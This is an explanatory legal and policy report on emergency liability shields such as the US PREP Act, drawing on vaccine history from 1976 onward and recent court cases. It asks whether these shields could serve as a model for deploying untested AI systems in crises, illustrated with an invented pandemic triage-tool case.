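# Emergency Liability Shields as a Precedent for Fast-Tracked AI in Crises

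## What is an emergency liability shield?

An emergency liability shield is a legal rule that protects the suppliers or users of a product from damages claims arising from its supply or use in an emergency. Governments have written such rules mainly for vaccines, drugs and medical devices, so that fear of lawsuits does not slow companies and hospitals in a pandemic or after a chemical attack. The best-known example is the US Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (the PREP Act), which lets the health secretary bar most lawsuits over products that counter a declared health threat. A similar problem may arise with AI if a hospital, relief agency or power company wants to use a system in a crisis before anyone has tested it thoroughly, and the developer hesitates to supply it without protection.

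### Negligence and product liability

Most lawsuits over accidental injury rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or firm would have taken, and thereby caused the harm. A hospital that chose its equipment sensibly and trained its staff properly can therefore hurt a patient without being negligent. Courts also take circumstances into account, so they do not expect an overwhelmed emergency department to work like a quiet one.

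In a product liability case, the injured person generally has to prove that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). The maker is then liable even if it was careful, a rule called strict liability. Many US courts have applied product liability only to tangible things such as cars and drugs, and have treated software as a service or a means of conveying ideas. Some courts have recently moved away from that view. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot's conversations with an underage user, a federal district court accepted that the chatbot was a product for claims about design defects, such as a lack of age checks. It dismissed the parts of the claim that were based on what the chatbot said. The Congressional Research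 Service reports that, as of August 2026, the lawsuits it surveyed over health-related AI were generally at an early stage and had produced no rulings on the merits.

Both kinds of liability compensate injured people and give companies a reason to take care. Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $200,000 and prevent injuries worth $1 million in damages. A company that expects to pay those damages will run the tests. If someone else will pay, the company saves $200,000 by skipping them, and only its reputation, its regulators or its conscience give it a reason not to. Economists call this tendency to take less care when others bear the cost moral hazard.

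The threat of lawsuits can also hold back products that people need. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a comparison of compensation schemes across several industries, Tran (2026) notes that COVID-19 vaccine makers faced possible expensive claims in many countries, which could have slowed production or limited supply. Whether a shield is justified depends on how large this effect is compared with the first.

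### A triage tool in a pandemic

An invented case helps show what the different legal tools do. During a pandemic, a hospital network buys an AI triage tool that uses arriving patients' symptoms and vital signs to recommend whether to admit them or send them home. The developer has tested it on a few thousand old records, none from people with the new disease. The tool rates a breathless woman as low risk. The nurse has forty people waiting and follows the tool's recommendation to send her home. She dies there two days later.

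Under ordinary law her family can sue the hospital network for negligence, either in adopting the tool on such thin evidence or in letting a nurse rely on it. They can also sue the developer for careless testing or a defective product. The outcome of either suit would be uncertain. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle who owes damages when an AI system causes harm, partly because both the developer and the deployer (the organization that puts the system to use) shape how it behaves. If the family loses or cannot afford to sue, it bears the whole cost of the death, as it would in any legal system without a rule that shifts the loss to someone else.

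### Five tools that governments use in emergencies

Governments have five easily confused tools. Two concern permission to use a product, and three concern money and lawsuits. The table applies each one separately to the triage case.

| Tool | What the government does | Can the family sue? | Who bears the cost of the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency use authorization | Permits use of a product before full approval | Yes | The hospital or developer if the family wins; otherwise the family |
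| Enforcement discretion | Announces that it will not enforce a normal requirement | Yes | The hospital or developer if the family wins; otherwise the family |
| Immunity | Bars lawsuits against protected parties | Only parties outside the shield, or on narrow grounds | Usually the family |
| Indemnification | Promises to pay damages that a supplier owes | Yes | Taxpayers if the family wins; otherwise the family |
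| No-fault compensation | Sets up a fund that pays without proof of negligence | Depends on the scheme | The fund, up to its limits; the family bears the rest |

**Emergency use authorization.** An emergency use authorization (EUA) is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use an unapproved medical product, or to use an approved one for a new purpose, in an emergency. The secretary of health, defense or homeland security must first determine that an emergency or a serious potential for one exists. The FDA can consider individual products only after the health secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021) explains that the FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential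 risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. Ordinary approval requires much stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness.

If the triage tool counts as a medical device, the FDA might authorize it based on those few thousand old records. The hospital could then use it lawfully. The authorization alone would not stop the family from suing, but the developer's lawyers would cite it as evidence of reasonable care. The family's lawyers would reply that "may be effective" is a low standard and that the developer knew how little testing it had done.

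**Enforcement discretion.** A regulator can also announce that it will not act against products that skip a normal requirement. *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (National Institutes of Health, 2024) explains that companies can then sell those products immediately, without advance approval from the FDA. The FDA mostly uses this approach for low-risk products, but also in public health emergencies, and it keeps the right to enforce the rules later if unexpected risks appear. The agency may never review a product sold this way, whereas under an EUA it weighs evidence about the product before allowing it.

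The FDA has already used this tool in a situation close to the triage case. The National Law Review reported that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA did not intend to regulate certain software that used established guidelines to help clinicians triage people with possible symptoms. Software that had learned its own patterns from patient records would fit that description less well than software that followed a published checklist. The FDA has since loosened its policy, but only in part. *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the agency now intends not to regulate some software that gives doctors a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The FDA still oversees software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event, which seems to include software that judges whether a breathless patient is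 about to deteriorate. Even when the FDA chooses not to regulate, its decision binds only the FDA, so the woman's family could still go to court.

**Immunity.** Immunity bars lawsuits, and it is what most people mean by a liability shield. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the part of the US health department that deals with emergencies, describes the broadest American version in *Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act*. A declaration under the Act protects those who develop, make, test, distribute, administer or use a countermeasure from claims for loss, except in cases of willful misconduct, which roughly means intentional wrongdoing. If such a declaration covered the triage tool, the family could not sue the developer or the hospital over the thin testing, even if it was careless. The family would bear the loss unless a compensation fund covered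 it.

Other shields are narrower. Arizona's *Emergency declaration for a public health pandemic* statute applies once the governor declares a pandemic emergency. Health professionals and hospitals that act in good faith are then not liable for injuries from care they give in support of the state's response, unless the claimant meets the demanding "clear and convincing evidence" standard of proof. The Joint Economic Committee's *State by State Summary* describes the District of Columbia's pandemic law as protecting health care providers, first responders and volunteers unless they were grossly negligent. These shields would probably help the hospital in the triage case, but they would do little for a software company, which is not a health care provider. The family could sue the developer instead, and the developer might have to bear the hospital's share of the blame.

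Under **indemnification**, the government lets the lawsuit proceed and promises to pay what the supplier owes. The Tran paper describes a long-standing American example from outside medicine. In the 1950s, private companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a single accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy private insurance, up to a ceiling of $50–65 million, and provided a federal guarantee for damages above that amount.

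A full indemnity is worth nearly as much as immunity to the developer of the triage tool, since neither leaves it with a bill. The two are very different for the family. Under an indemnity, they can still sue, compel the developer to hand over its testing records, and collect damages if they prove negligence or a defect. Because the treasury would pay those damages, the government has its own reason to ask, before it signs the contract, how well the developer tested the tool. It is unclear whether officials would use that leverage in the first weeks of a pandemic.

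**No-fault compensation.** A no-fault scheme pays injured people from a fund without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. Tran recounts that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the international vaccine-sharing program COVAX, the World Health Organization and UNICEF backed such schemes, which also reached people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. Claimants still had to link their injuries to the vaccine.

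That remaining step could be the hard one for the woman's family. She already had a dangerous disease when she arrived at the hospital, so a fund would have to decide whether she would have lived if the nurse had admitted her. The family's position would also depend on whether they could still sue, since a government can pair a fund with immunity and leave the fund as the only source of compensation.

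Tran finds considerable academic support for no-fault compensation for AI injuries, because fault and causation are hard to trace in these systems. The dispute is over who should finance it. Private companies build most AI for profit, and a taxpayer-funded scheme would let them keep the gains while the public absorbed the losses. This objection is weaker where the state deploys the system or benefits directly from it. If the health ministry had told hospitals to adopt the triage tool, the public would have a better reason to pay for its mistakes than if the network had bought it to save on staff.

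### Permission and protection are separate decisions

US law separates the decision to permit a product from the decision to protect its supplier from liability. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page states that a PREP Act declaration is distinct from the declaration that allows EUAs, and that neither depends on a formal public health emergency. The three can therefore start and end at different times. The COVID-19 public health emergency expired on May 11, 2023, but the FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* give December 26, 2026, more than three years later, as the end date for the emergency authorizations for COVID-19 tests, masks and other devices.

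The PREP Act can protect products it defines as covered countermeasures, which include medical products with an EUA. An authorization for the triage tool could therefore make it eligible for immunity, although a PREP Act declaration would still have to cover it. Officials who meant only to let hospitals use the tool could end up shielding its developer as well, without giving it much more thought.

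### Where things stand for AI

No government appears to have enacted or formally proposed an immunity statute specifically for AI in emergencies. This is more certain for the United States than for other countries, where a less publicized bill could exist. Three proposals that have drawn attention would protect AI companies, but none seems to depend on a declared emergency. The RISE Act of 2025, a US Senate bill, would give certain AI developers immunity from civil claims. Tolomia, in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026), describes an Illinois bill that would limit suits over catastrophic harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has analyzed a bill to protect AI systems that hold a private certificate of safety.

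The political mood in Washington has also turned against blanket protection. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would not give AI labs a "liability shield" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). Weeks later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would make AI developers easier to sue (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

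Existing emergency law may matter more than any of these bills, because much of it does not mention technology. Arizona's statute protects a hospital's "action or omission" while it provides care, and following an AI recommendation counts as an action. The practical questions are therefore how far laws written for vaccines, drugs and doctors already cover AI systems, and which of their features a legislature should copy if it writes a new one.

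## Why did governments begin to shield emergency products from lawsuits?

The United States began shielding medical products from lawsuits in 1976, after a vaccination campaign stalled that summer because no insurer would cover the vaccine makers. Congress restarted the campaign by making the federal government the defendant in every injury claim. It passed more laws on vaccine lawsuits in 1986, 2002 and 2005, each with different terms for the companies and for the people their products might injure.

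### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new flu virus among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Federal health officials recommended vaccinating the whole population before the next winter. President Gerald Ford agreed, and Congress provided $135 million in April. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) planned to buy about 200 million doses from four manufacturers.

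Manufacturers were worried by a recent court decision, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). The case concerned a Texas baby who developed polio after receiving Wyeth's oral vaccine at a public clinic. The jury awarded $200,000, even though Wyeth had enclosed a printed warning with the vaccine and experts testified that the child had probably caught the disease naturally. The appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that Wyeth knew clinics gave the vaccine without individual medical advice and so had to make sure that the warning reached families. According to the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985), a skeptical lawyer could conclude from this and a later ruling that manufacturers would pay for any injury, whatever they did. HEW now wanted to give a new vaccine to almost everyone, often in the same kind of clinic.

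The insurers worried more about legal fees than about awards. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) explain in *Liability*, a chapter of their study of the swine flu program, that the policies obliged insurers to defend the drug companies in court, even against groundless suits. Nobody knew how many suits 200 million doses would produce. Staats (1977), in *The Swine Flu Program*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), cites one insurance official who estimated that legal defense alone would cost $9.5 billion to $25 billion, even if every claim was baseless. But between 1970 and 1975, manufacturers had distributed over 70 million doses of flu vaccine and faced fewer than 20 claims, the largest of which they settled for $26,000.

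On June 25 an insurance trade association told federal officials that the manufacturers' existing insurance would end on June 30. The companies then kept the vaccine in bulk instead of bottling it. HEW had offered to take over the duty to warn patients, but it could not promise to pay damages because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from taking on open-ended debts without approval from Congress.

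Many officials and legislators doubted that the threat was real. One HEW official told Neustadt and Fineberg that the number of vaccine companies had been falling for years for reasons unrelated to liability. At a hearing in June, Representative Henry Waxman asked whether insurers were using the pandemic to "blackmail the American people" into paying higher rates. Congress sent the parties back to bargain. *Legislation*, the next chapter of the same study, describes how the insurers then tried to assemble a pool and found nobody willing to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. On July 30 they said they could not cover the vaccine on any terms, which suggests they were not simply holding out for a better price.

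By then 100 million doses sat in vats, and there had been no swine flu cases anywhere in the world for six months. An unrelated outbreak revived the bill. On August 1 the press began reporting that an unknown respiratory illness was killing people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania, and for four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. Laboratory tests ruled it out by August 5, but the bill already had momentum. Both chambers passed it on August 10, though House members had no printed copies, and Ford signed it two days later.

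The U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976) allowed people injured by the vaccine to bring claims only against the United States. They could use any ground that state law would have given them against the manufacturer or clinic, including negligence and strict liability, but they gave up trial by jury and most chance of punitive damages. The government could recover its costs from any company or clinic that had been negligent. The law protected companies from patients' lawsuits, as an immunity would, while leaving injured people a solvent defendant, as an indemnity would.

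The law brought insurers back almost at once. They now had to cover only the government's right to recover from manufacturers for negligence, and more than 60 insurers sold the manufacturers $220 million of cover for a premium of $8.65 million. The government funded the premium and the first $10 million of losses, which the manufacturers were supposed to bear. Staats expected the insurers to keep nearly the whole premium as profit. The manufacturers were still legally liable for their own negligence, but public money covered most of what they were likely to owe.

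Staats attributes the delay in first deliveries from July to October mainly to the liability dispute. Three of the four manufacturers said they had kept producing at full capacity throughout, so the dispute delayed bottling and delivery more than production. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that the dispute also damaged public trust, because people took the companies' demand for protection as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. David Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in 1976 and lost his job over the program, so he had reason to spread the blame. He also recalls that in January 1976, before the outbreak, the CDC proposed compensating people injured by vaccines, and the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with the handwritten note "This is not a problem."

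Vaccinations began on October 1 and reached 45 million people, 22 percent of the population, in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. On December 16 officials halted the program after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. A few days later the CDC's *Guillain-Barre Syndrome* (1976) reported 172 cases, 99 of them in people who had received the vaccine. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports that national surveillance found 1,098 cases between October and January, including 532 people who had recently been vaccinated. About a fifth of the population accounted for almost half of the cases. The National Research Council estimates one case for every 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated.

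In June 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, announced that people who had developed the syndrome because of the vaccine would not have to prove negligence. He said the consent form had not mentioned the risk and the government had urged people to get vaccinated. In a 1981 report, GAO counted 3,965 claims and 1,384 lawsuits as of October 1980, with some overlap between them, and about $13.2 million paid. Settled claims had taken an average of 611 days. By December 1983 the government had paid more than $73 million, which the National Research Council calculated was less than $2 for each person vaccinated.

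That total casts doubt on the insurers' forecast. If the program had reached 200 million people at the same rate, the payments would have come to about $325 million, a small fraction of $9.5 billion. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the government's legal costs, and claims procedures without juries probably discouraged some weak suits. The insurers were still right that they could not predict the losses. Nobody had planned for Guillain-Barré syndrome, and courts sometimes made awards that the scientific evidence barely supported. One woman won $324,275 for an illness that doctors diagnosed six months after her vaccination, although the evidence tied the vaccine to cases within about ten weeks.

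### Childhood vaccines, 1986

Congress called the 1976 arrangement temporary and ordered a study of alternatives, including a compensation system. The National Research Council observes that the promised permanent solution faded as quickly as the emergency had. Two states went further. In 1977 Maryland protected participants in approved vaccination programs unless they were grossly negligent, though manufacturers still had to take ordinary care in preparing the vaccine. California limited lawsuits over vaccines it required for children and set up a fund to care for children who had severe reactions.

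The national problem returned in the 1980s without an epidemic. *Balancing Consumer and Industry Interests in Public Health* (Rutkow, Maggy and colleagues, 2007) traces it to an NBC broadcast in April 1982 about children harmed by the combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus (DPT). Four parents then founded a group called Dissatisfied Parents Together, and lawsuits multiplied. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*, some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices, which threatened the supply of routine childhood vaccines.

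Congress took more than three years to agree on the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Manufacturers needed relief from lawsuits to keep selling vaccines, but parents who had organized because of their children's injuries were unlikely to accept a bar on lawsuits with nothing in return. Legislators also remembered the swine flu litigation and wanted a less adversarial process than lawsuits against the government. The Act therefore created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. They may refuse its award and sue, but they cannot recover damages for an unavoidable side effect if the manufacturer made the vaccine properly and sold it with proper warnings.

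The 1986 law covered routine vaccines, whose suppliers were leaving the market, rather than emergency products. It showed that Congress could protect companies while still compensating injured people, provided it had years rather than days to work out the terms.

### Smallpox, 2003

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed, the Bush administration feared that terrorists might release smallpox and decided to vaccinate the health workers who would treat the first patients. This time, legal protection came before the vaccinations. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 included a section that protected the makers of smallpox vaccine and those who administered it from tort liability (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

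Congress had not yet provided a compensation fund to accompany the liability shield. A nurse who had a severe reaction to the smallpox vaccine could claim against the federal government, but only by proving negligence. That was little help, because the vaccine contains a live virus and can cause serious illness even when it is made and given carefully. Claimants injured by the 1976 swine flu vaccine, by contrast, could use any grounds state law allowed, and the government later stopped requiring proof of negligence for Guillain-Barré syndrome.

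The campaign began in January 2003 with a target of about 500,000 health workers, but fewer than 40,000 took the vaccine. Unions and hospitals had objected to the lack of compensation from the start, and some workers did not know whether they would receive sick pay if the vaccine made them ill. Congress created a compensation fund at the end of April, after most participants had already been vaccinated.

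The lack of compensation was only one cause of the shortfall. Doctors had seen no natural case of smallpox since the 1970s, and many health workers doubted that an attack was likely enough to justify the vaccine's risks. Some hospitals feared that newly vaccinated staff would pass the vaccine virus to patients. In March, reports of heart inflammation among vaccinated people made the vaccine look riskier, and no smallpox attack followed the invasion of Iraq. Few workers came forward once the fund existed, but by then these other reasons had grown stronger, so it is unclear how many would have volunteered if Congress had acted earlier.

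The shield worked as Congress intended, since manufacturers supplied the vaccine and clinics agreed to give it. It did not address low uptake, because protecting suppliers from lawsuits gives volunteers no reason to accept a risk. That protection may also give them a reason to refuse if they learn that they would bear the cost of an injury themselves.

### The PREP Act, 2005

In 2005, H5N1 bird flu was spreading around the world and had infected some people. The swine flu and smallpox laws had each covered a single disease, so protecting a new vaccine from lawsuits would have required another act of Congress, possibly in the middle of an outbreak. Supporters of the PREP Act wanted a permanent law that the health secretary could activate. Its leading advocate, Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist, argued that companies would not invest in pandemic vaccines while they faced unlimited lawsuits.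 The law was meant to prevent a refusal like the one in 1976, when manufacturers would not release their swine flu vaccine before Congress acted.

The PREP Act passed quickly and with little public debate. Legislators added it to an emergency spending bill for the Defense Department (Insurance Journal, *How Liability Immunity for Vaccinations Affects Healthcare*, 2021). The House agreed to the package on December 19, and President George W. Bush signed it on December 30 (Cohen, *Pandemic Flu Liability Limitation Legislation*, 2005). Democratic opponents, including Senator Edward Kennedy, objected to deciding the question in a military spending bill and argued that the Act gave drug companies sweeping protection without guaranteeing anything to the people their products injured.

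The text of the PREP Act partly supported the second objection. The Congressional Research Service (2007) judged that the act limited injured people's ability to recover damages more severely than most federal laws that restrict lawsuits. In 1976 the government had taken the manufacturers' place as defendant, but the PREP Act also protected the United States from suits. Injured people could instead turn to a new compensation fund, but only if Congress appropriated money for it. Congress had again enacted the shield before funding the compensation, less than three years after health workers had turned down the smallpox vaccine.

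## How does the main US shield, the PREP Act, work?

The PREP Act blocks almost every damages claim over a medical product once the health secretary has published a declaration that covers it. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, and no plaintiff appears to have won a judgment under it. In 2026 two federal appeals courts read the immunity broadly. One applied it to a drug company's alleged broken promise to a trial volunteer, and the other applied it to a doctor's prescription of a common steroid. Much of the protection for COVID-19 products runs until the end of 2029, although the health department is ending the products' emergency authorizations sooner.

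### The secretary's declaration

The Act is section 247d-6d of *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code. The immunity starts only when the secretary determines that a disease or other health threat is a public health emergency or poses a credible risk of becoming one. The secretary then publishes a declaration in the Federal Register recommending the manufacture, testing or use of particular countermeasures. The declaration must specify the disease, dates, population and area for which the immunity applies. It can also limit the immunity to products distributed in a certain way, such as through federal contracts.

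Congress gave the secretary wide discretion. The Act requires the secretary to consider whether it is desirable to encourage the product's development and use, but it does not require any finding about how well the maker has tested the product or what injured people will receive. No federal or state court may review the decision. The secretary has to send Congress an explanation within 30 days but does not need its approval. A declaration overrides conflicting state laws about the product. The secretary can amend it later but cannot remove immunity for past uses.

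Declarations vary greatly in scope. In May 2026 the health department (HHS) issued one after an outbreak of Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people, on the cruise ship M/V Hondius. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) covers one antiviral drug, favipiravir, for people who may have been exposed to the virus on the ship and for their close contacts. It covers only voluntary use under an investigational new drug application, which lets researchers give people a drug the FDA hasn't approved. The notice set the immunity to run through July 18, with another month for clearing leftover stock.

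The COVID-19 declaration of March 2020 is far broader, and successive secretaries have amended it 12 times. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) covers any drug, vaccine, test or device used against the disease that meets the Act's definition. It protects veterinarians and dental students who give COVID-19 vaccines under certain conditions. It also protects pharmacists who give seasonal flu vaccines, because flu cases could further burden hospitals during a COVID-19 outbreak. The protection can extend to decisions to withhold a product. If a nurse gives the last dose of vaccine to the more vulnerable of two patients, the other patient may be unable to sue over not receiving it.

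### Who has protection

The Act protects "covered persons": the United States, manufacturers, distributors, program planners and qualified persons, along with their officials, agents and employees. Manufacturers include firms that supply parts, services, research tools or intellectual property for the product. A laboratory that ran tests for a vaccine company therefore has the same protection as the company. Qualified persons are mainly licensed health professionals, but the secretary can add other groups, and added students in the COVID-19 declaration.

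Program planners, the least obvious group, include state and local governments and anyone else who supervises or administers a program for providing or using a countermeasure. The group also includes people who set the program's requirements, give it scientific or technical advice, or provide a building for it. HHS notes that a private employer or a community group can qualify, so a company that runs a vaccination clinic for its staff can have immunity even if it employs no doctors. The Act can therefore protect organizations that deploy a product as well as the firms that make it.

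### Which products qualify

The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* lists four types of covered countermeasure:

- pandemic or epidemic products
- security countermeasures, which are aimed at biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats
- drugs, biological products and devices with an emergency use authorization
- respirators that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health has approved

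A pandemic or epidemic product must be a drug, biological product or device made or used to diagnose, prevent or treat the disease, to limit the harm of the epidemic, to treat serious side effects of another countermeasure, or to make another countermeasure work better. It must also have ordinary FDA approval, clearance or licensing; an emergency use authorization; or an exemption that allows research on it in people. The research exemption extends the shield to clinical trials, before anyone knows whether the product works.

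A product sold only because the FDA has announced enforcement discretion has no approval, authorization or research exemption. It therefore seems to fall outside the Act under these status requirements, even if hospitals depend on it. Whether software can be a device is a separate question.

### What counts as a loss, and where the limits lie

The Act bars claims for "any type of loss", including death, physical and mental injury, fear of injury, medical monitoring costs, property damage, and business interruption. The loss must be causally related to someone's use of the countermeasure, but the cause can lie in almost any stage of the product's life, including its design, testing, labeling, marketing and sale. HHS interprets the Act as blocking a negligence claim against a manufacturer over how it created a vaccine, and one against a doctor who prescribed the wrong dose.

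The immunity's time limits are based on when the patient used the product. If a patient took a covered drug in 2021 and discovers an injury from it in 2035, the immunity still applies. The patient must also have used the product for the disease specified in the declaration. Courts presume this for any use while the declaration is in effect, unless the plaintiff shows otherwise.

A declaration's limits on population and place affect only some defendants. Doctors and program planners have immunity if the patient was in the population and area the declaration covers, or if they could reasonably have believed so. Manufacturers and distributors keep their immunity regardless of who receives the product or where, presumably because they cannot control that after shipping it. Neither the COVID-19 nor the Andes virus declaration sets a geographic limit.

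### Willful misconduct

Injured people can bring one kind of lawsuit under the Act, for death or serious physical injury caused by a covered person's willful misconduct. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or requires treatment to prevent such permanent harm. The plaintiff must prove three things about what the defendant did:

- **Wrongful purpose.** The defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose.
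- **No justification.** The defendant acted knowingly without legal or factual justification.
- **Extreme risk.** The defendant disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

Suppose a declaration covered the AI triage tool from the invented pandemic case, and the developer sold the tool without telling hospitals that its data showed the tool often rated patients with the new disease as low risk. A jury might well find this reckless, but the U.S. Code sets a higher standard for willful misconduct than for negligence or recklessness. The developer would argue that selling a triage tool is not a wrongful purpose. It could add that the tool did more good than harm because it helped overloaded nurses reach many other patients sooner.

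Someone injured by a vaccine would find it especially difficult to show that harm outweighed benefit. A manufacturer might deliberately hide a severe side effect that strikes one person in 50,000. If the vaccine prevents deaths at a much higher rate, the manufacturer's lawyers could argue that the harm never came close to outweighing the benefit.

Plaintiffs must prove willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Doctors and program planners have not committed willful misconduct if they followed the secretary's guidance and health officials learned of the relevant injuries within seven days of their discovery. Manufacturers and distributors have an even stronger defense. If federal health or drug law regulates their conduct, it does not count as willful misconduct unless the government has brought its own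 enforcement action and obtained a result such as a conviction, a fine or a recall. In practice, an injured person can rarely sue a vaccine company that regulators have chosen not to act against, and during a pandemic the government may also be that company's largest customer.

Plaintiffs also face procedural obstacles. They must sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., swear to the complaint, set out detailed facts for each element of the claim, and attach an affidavit from a physician who did not treat the patient. They cannot demand the defendant's records until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss, and a defendant who loses that motion can appeal before handing anything over. A plaintiff must therefore describe what a company intended before seeing the internal documents that might reveal it. Courts reduce any damages by what the plaintiff receives from health insurance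 and similar sources.

A panel of three judges must hear the early motions, and this rule has led an appeals court to revive at least one case. *Pfizer COVID Vaccine Suit Needs 3-Judge Court, Panel Finds* (Curley, 2026) reports that the parents of a 14-year-old girl who died after receiving a COVID-19 vaccine sued Pfizer, federal officials and a pediatrician's office. A single judge dismissed the case, but the appeals court set the dismissal aside because one judge had no power to decide the motion alone, according to *D.C. Circuit Vacates COVID Vaccine PREP Act Suit Dismissal As Violating Act* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling was procedural, so the parents still have to convince three judges that their allegations amount to willful misconduct.

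### A broken promise: *Dressen v. AstraZeneca*

In November 2020, Brianne Dressen received AstraZeneca's experimental COVID-19 vaccine in a clinical trial and then suffered debilitating injuries. According to Judge Hartz (2026) in *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*, the consent form Dressen had signed said that the company would pay the reasonable costs of treating injuries caused by the vaccine. It also said that a federal order might limit her right to sue and that a government program might compensate her. When AstraZeneca rejected her request for care and compensation, she sued for breach of contract.

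The district court let the case proceed in 2024. It reasoned that giving someone a vaccine cannot by itself break a contract, and that AstraZeneca had made a separate promise that happened to concern a vaccine. The judge worried that the company's reading of the Act would let it break any promise to trial participants, including one to pay them $125 for each visit.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, reversed that decision on July 23, 2026. It noted that the Act bars "all claims for loss" without distinguishing between types of lawsuit, and that Dressen sought damages for medical costs and emotional distress, which fit the Act's definition of loss. The definition also includes business interruption, which companies often sue over under contracts. Congress also knew how to write an exception for contracts, since it had included one in a law protecting gun manufacturers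 two months before it passed the PREP Act.

On causation, Dressen argued that AstraZeneca's refusal to pay had caused her loss. The court replied that an event can have several causes, and that it was enough if the loss would not have happened without the vaccine. Without the injection, she would have had no injury and no bill for AstraZeneca to refuse. The court found support in the Act's wording, which requires a closer causal link ("proximately caused") for willful misconduct suits than for immunity.

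Dressen also argued that because the compensation program pays only for serious injury or death, Congress did not intend to bar claims the program would never pay. The court found no such link between immunity and compensation in the Act. It worried that the link would expose companies to a flood of lawsuits over minor injuries, and that patients could relabel ordinary injury claims as contract claims, for instance by arguing that a company had broken an implied warranty.

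Her strongest practical argument was that people will avoid medical trials if companies can break their promises to pay for injuries. The low turnout for smallpox vaccination in 2003 suggests this worry is reasonable. Hartz accepted that the immunity might be bad policy but held that the choice belonged to Congress.

The appeals court sent back to the district court the question of whether AstraZeneca gave up its immunity by promising to pay for trial injuries. The district court must first decide whether a company can waive the immunity. If companies cannot, such promises may be hard to enforce in court whenever a declaration is in effect.

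### A steroid prescription: *Waters v. Kory*

The Second Circuit's *Waters v. Kory* (August 26, 2026) concerned an older, widely used drug. Edward James Waters caught COVID-19 in November 2021, and Dr. Pierre Kory treated him remotely. The rest of this account comes from the complaint by Waters's estate, which the judges had to accept as true at this stage. Kory prescribed prednisone, a steroid that can contribute to stomach ulcers, especially in older patients at high doses. A hospital later gave Waters more steroids along with a drug to protect his stomach. After his release, Kory prescribed another round of prednisone without reviewing the details of the hospital treatment or adding a protective drug. Waters died of organ failure after an ulcer perforated.

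The estate sued for negligence and failure to obtain informed consent. The district court refused to apply the PREP Act, but the Second Circuit reversed, holding that the prescription had a causal relationship with the death. The estate complained partly that Kory had left out the protective drug, but the harm still came from the prednisone. A third claim, under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law, failed because state law does not allow patients to use that statute for what is really a malpractice claim.

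Prednisone was an existing drug whose manufacturer needed no encouragement to make it, but it still qualified because a pandemic product can be an approved drug that a doctor uses against the disease. Kory, who practiced in another state, also qualified. A law.co summary describes him as a qualified out-of-state physician, and the COVID-19 declaration covers health workers who use telehealth to treat patients across state lines.

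Waters had also taken prednisone for gout around the same time. If a gout prescription alone had caused the ulcer, his family could probably have sued, because the declaration doesn't cover gout. Immunity depends on the disease the doctor was treating, so federal immunity can cover one prescription while ordinary malpractice law applies to another.

Both appeals courts also allowed defendants to appeal as soon as a trial judge denies them immunity, because the Act protects them from the lawsuit itself as well as from damages. These appeals can take a long time. In Dressen's case, more than 20 months passed between the two rulings on immunity, and the trial court has not yet decided whether AstraZeneca broke its promise.

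### Claims outside the Act

The immunity has limits. Kass (2025), in *PREP Act Won't Save COVID Test Manufacturer From IP Suit*, reports that a federal judge in Maine refused to let a maker of COVID-19 test swabs use the Act to escape a patent lawsuit. The result fits the Act's causation requirement, because a patent holder loses money when a rival makes and sells a copy of its product, even if no patient ever uses one. Dressen's loss, by contrast, depended on her having received the vaccine.

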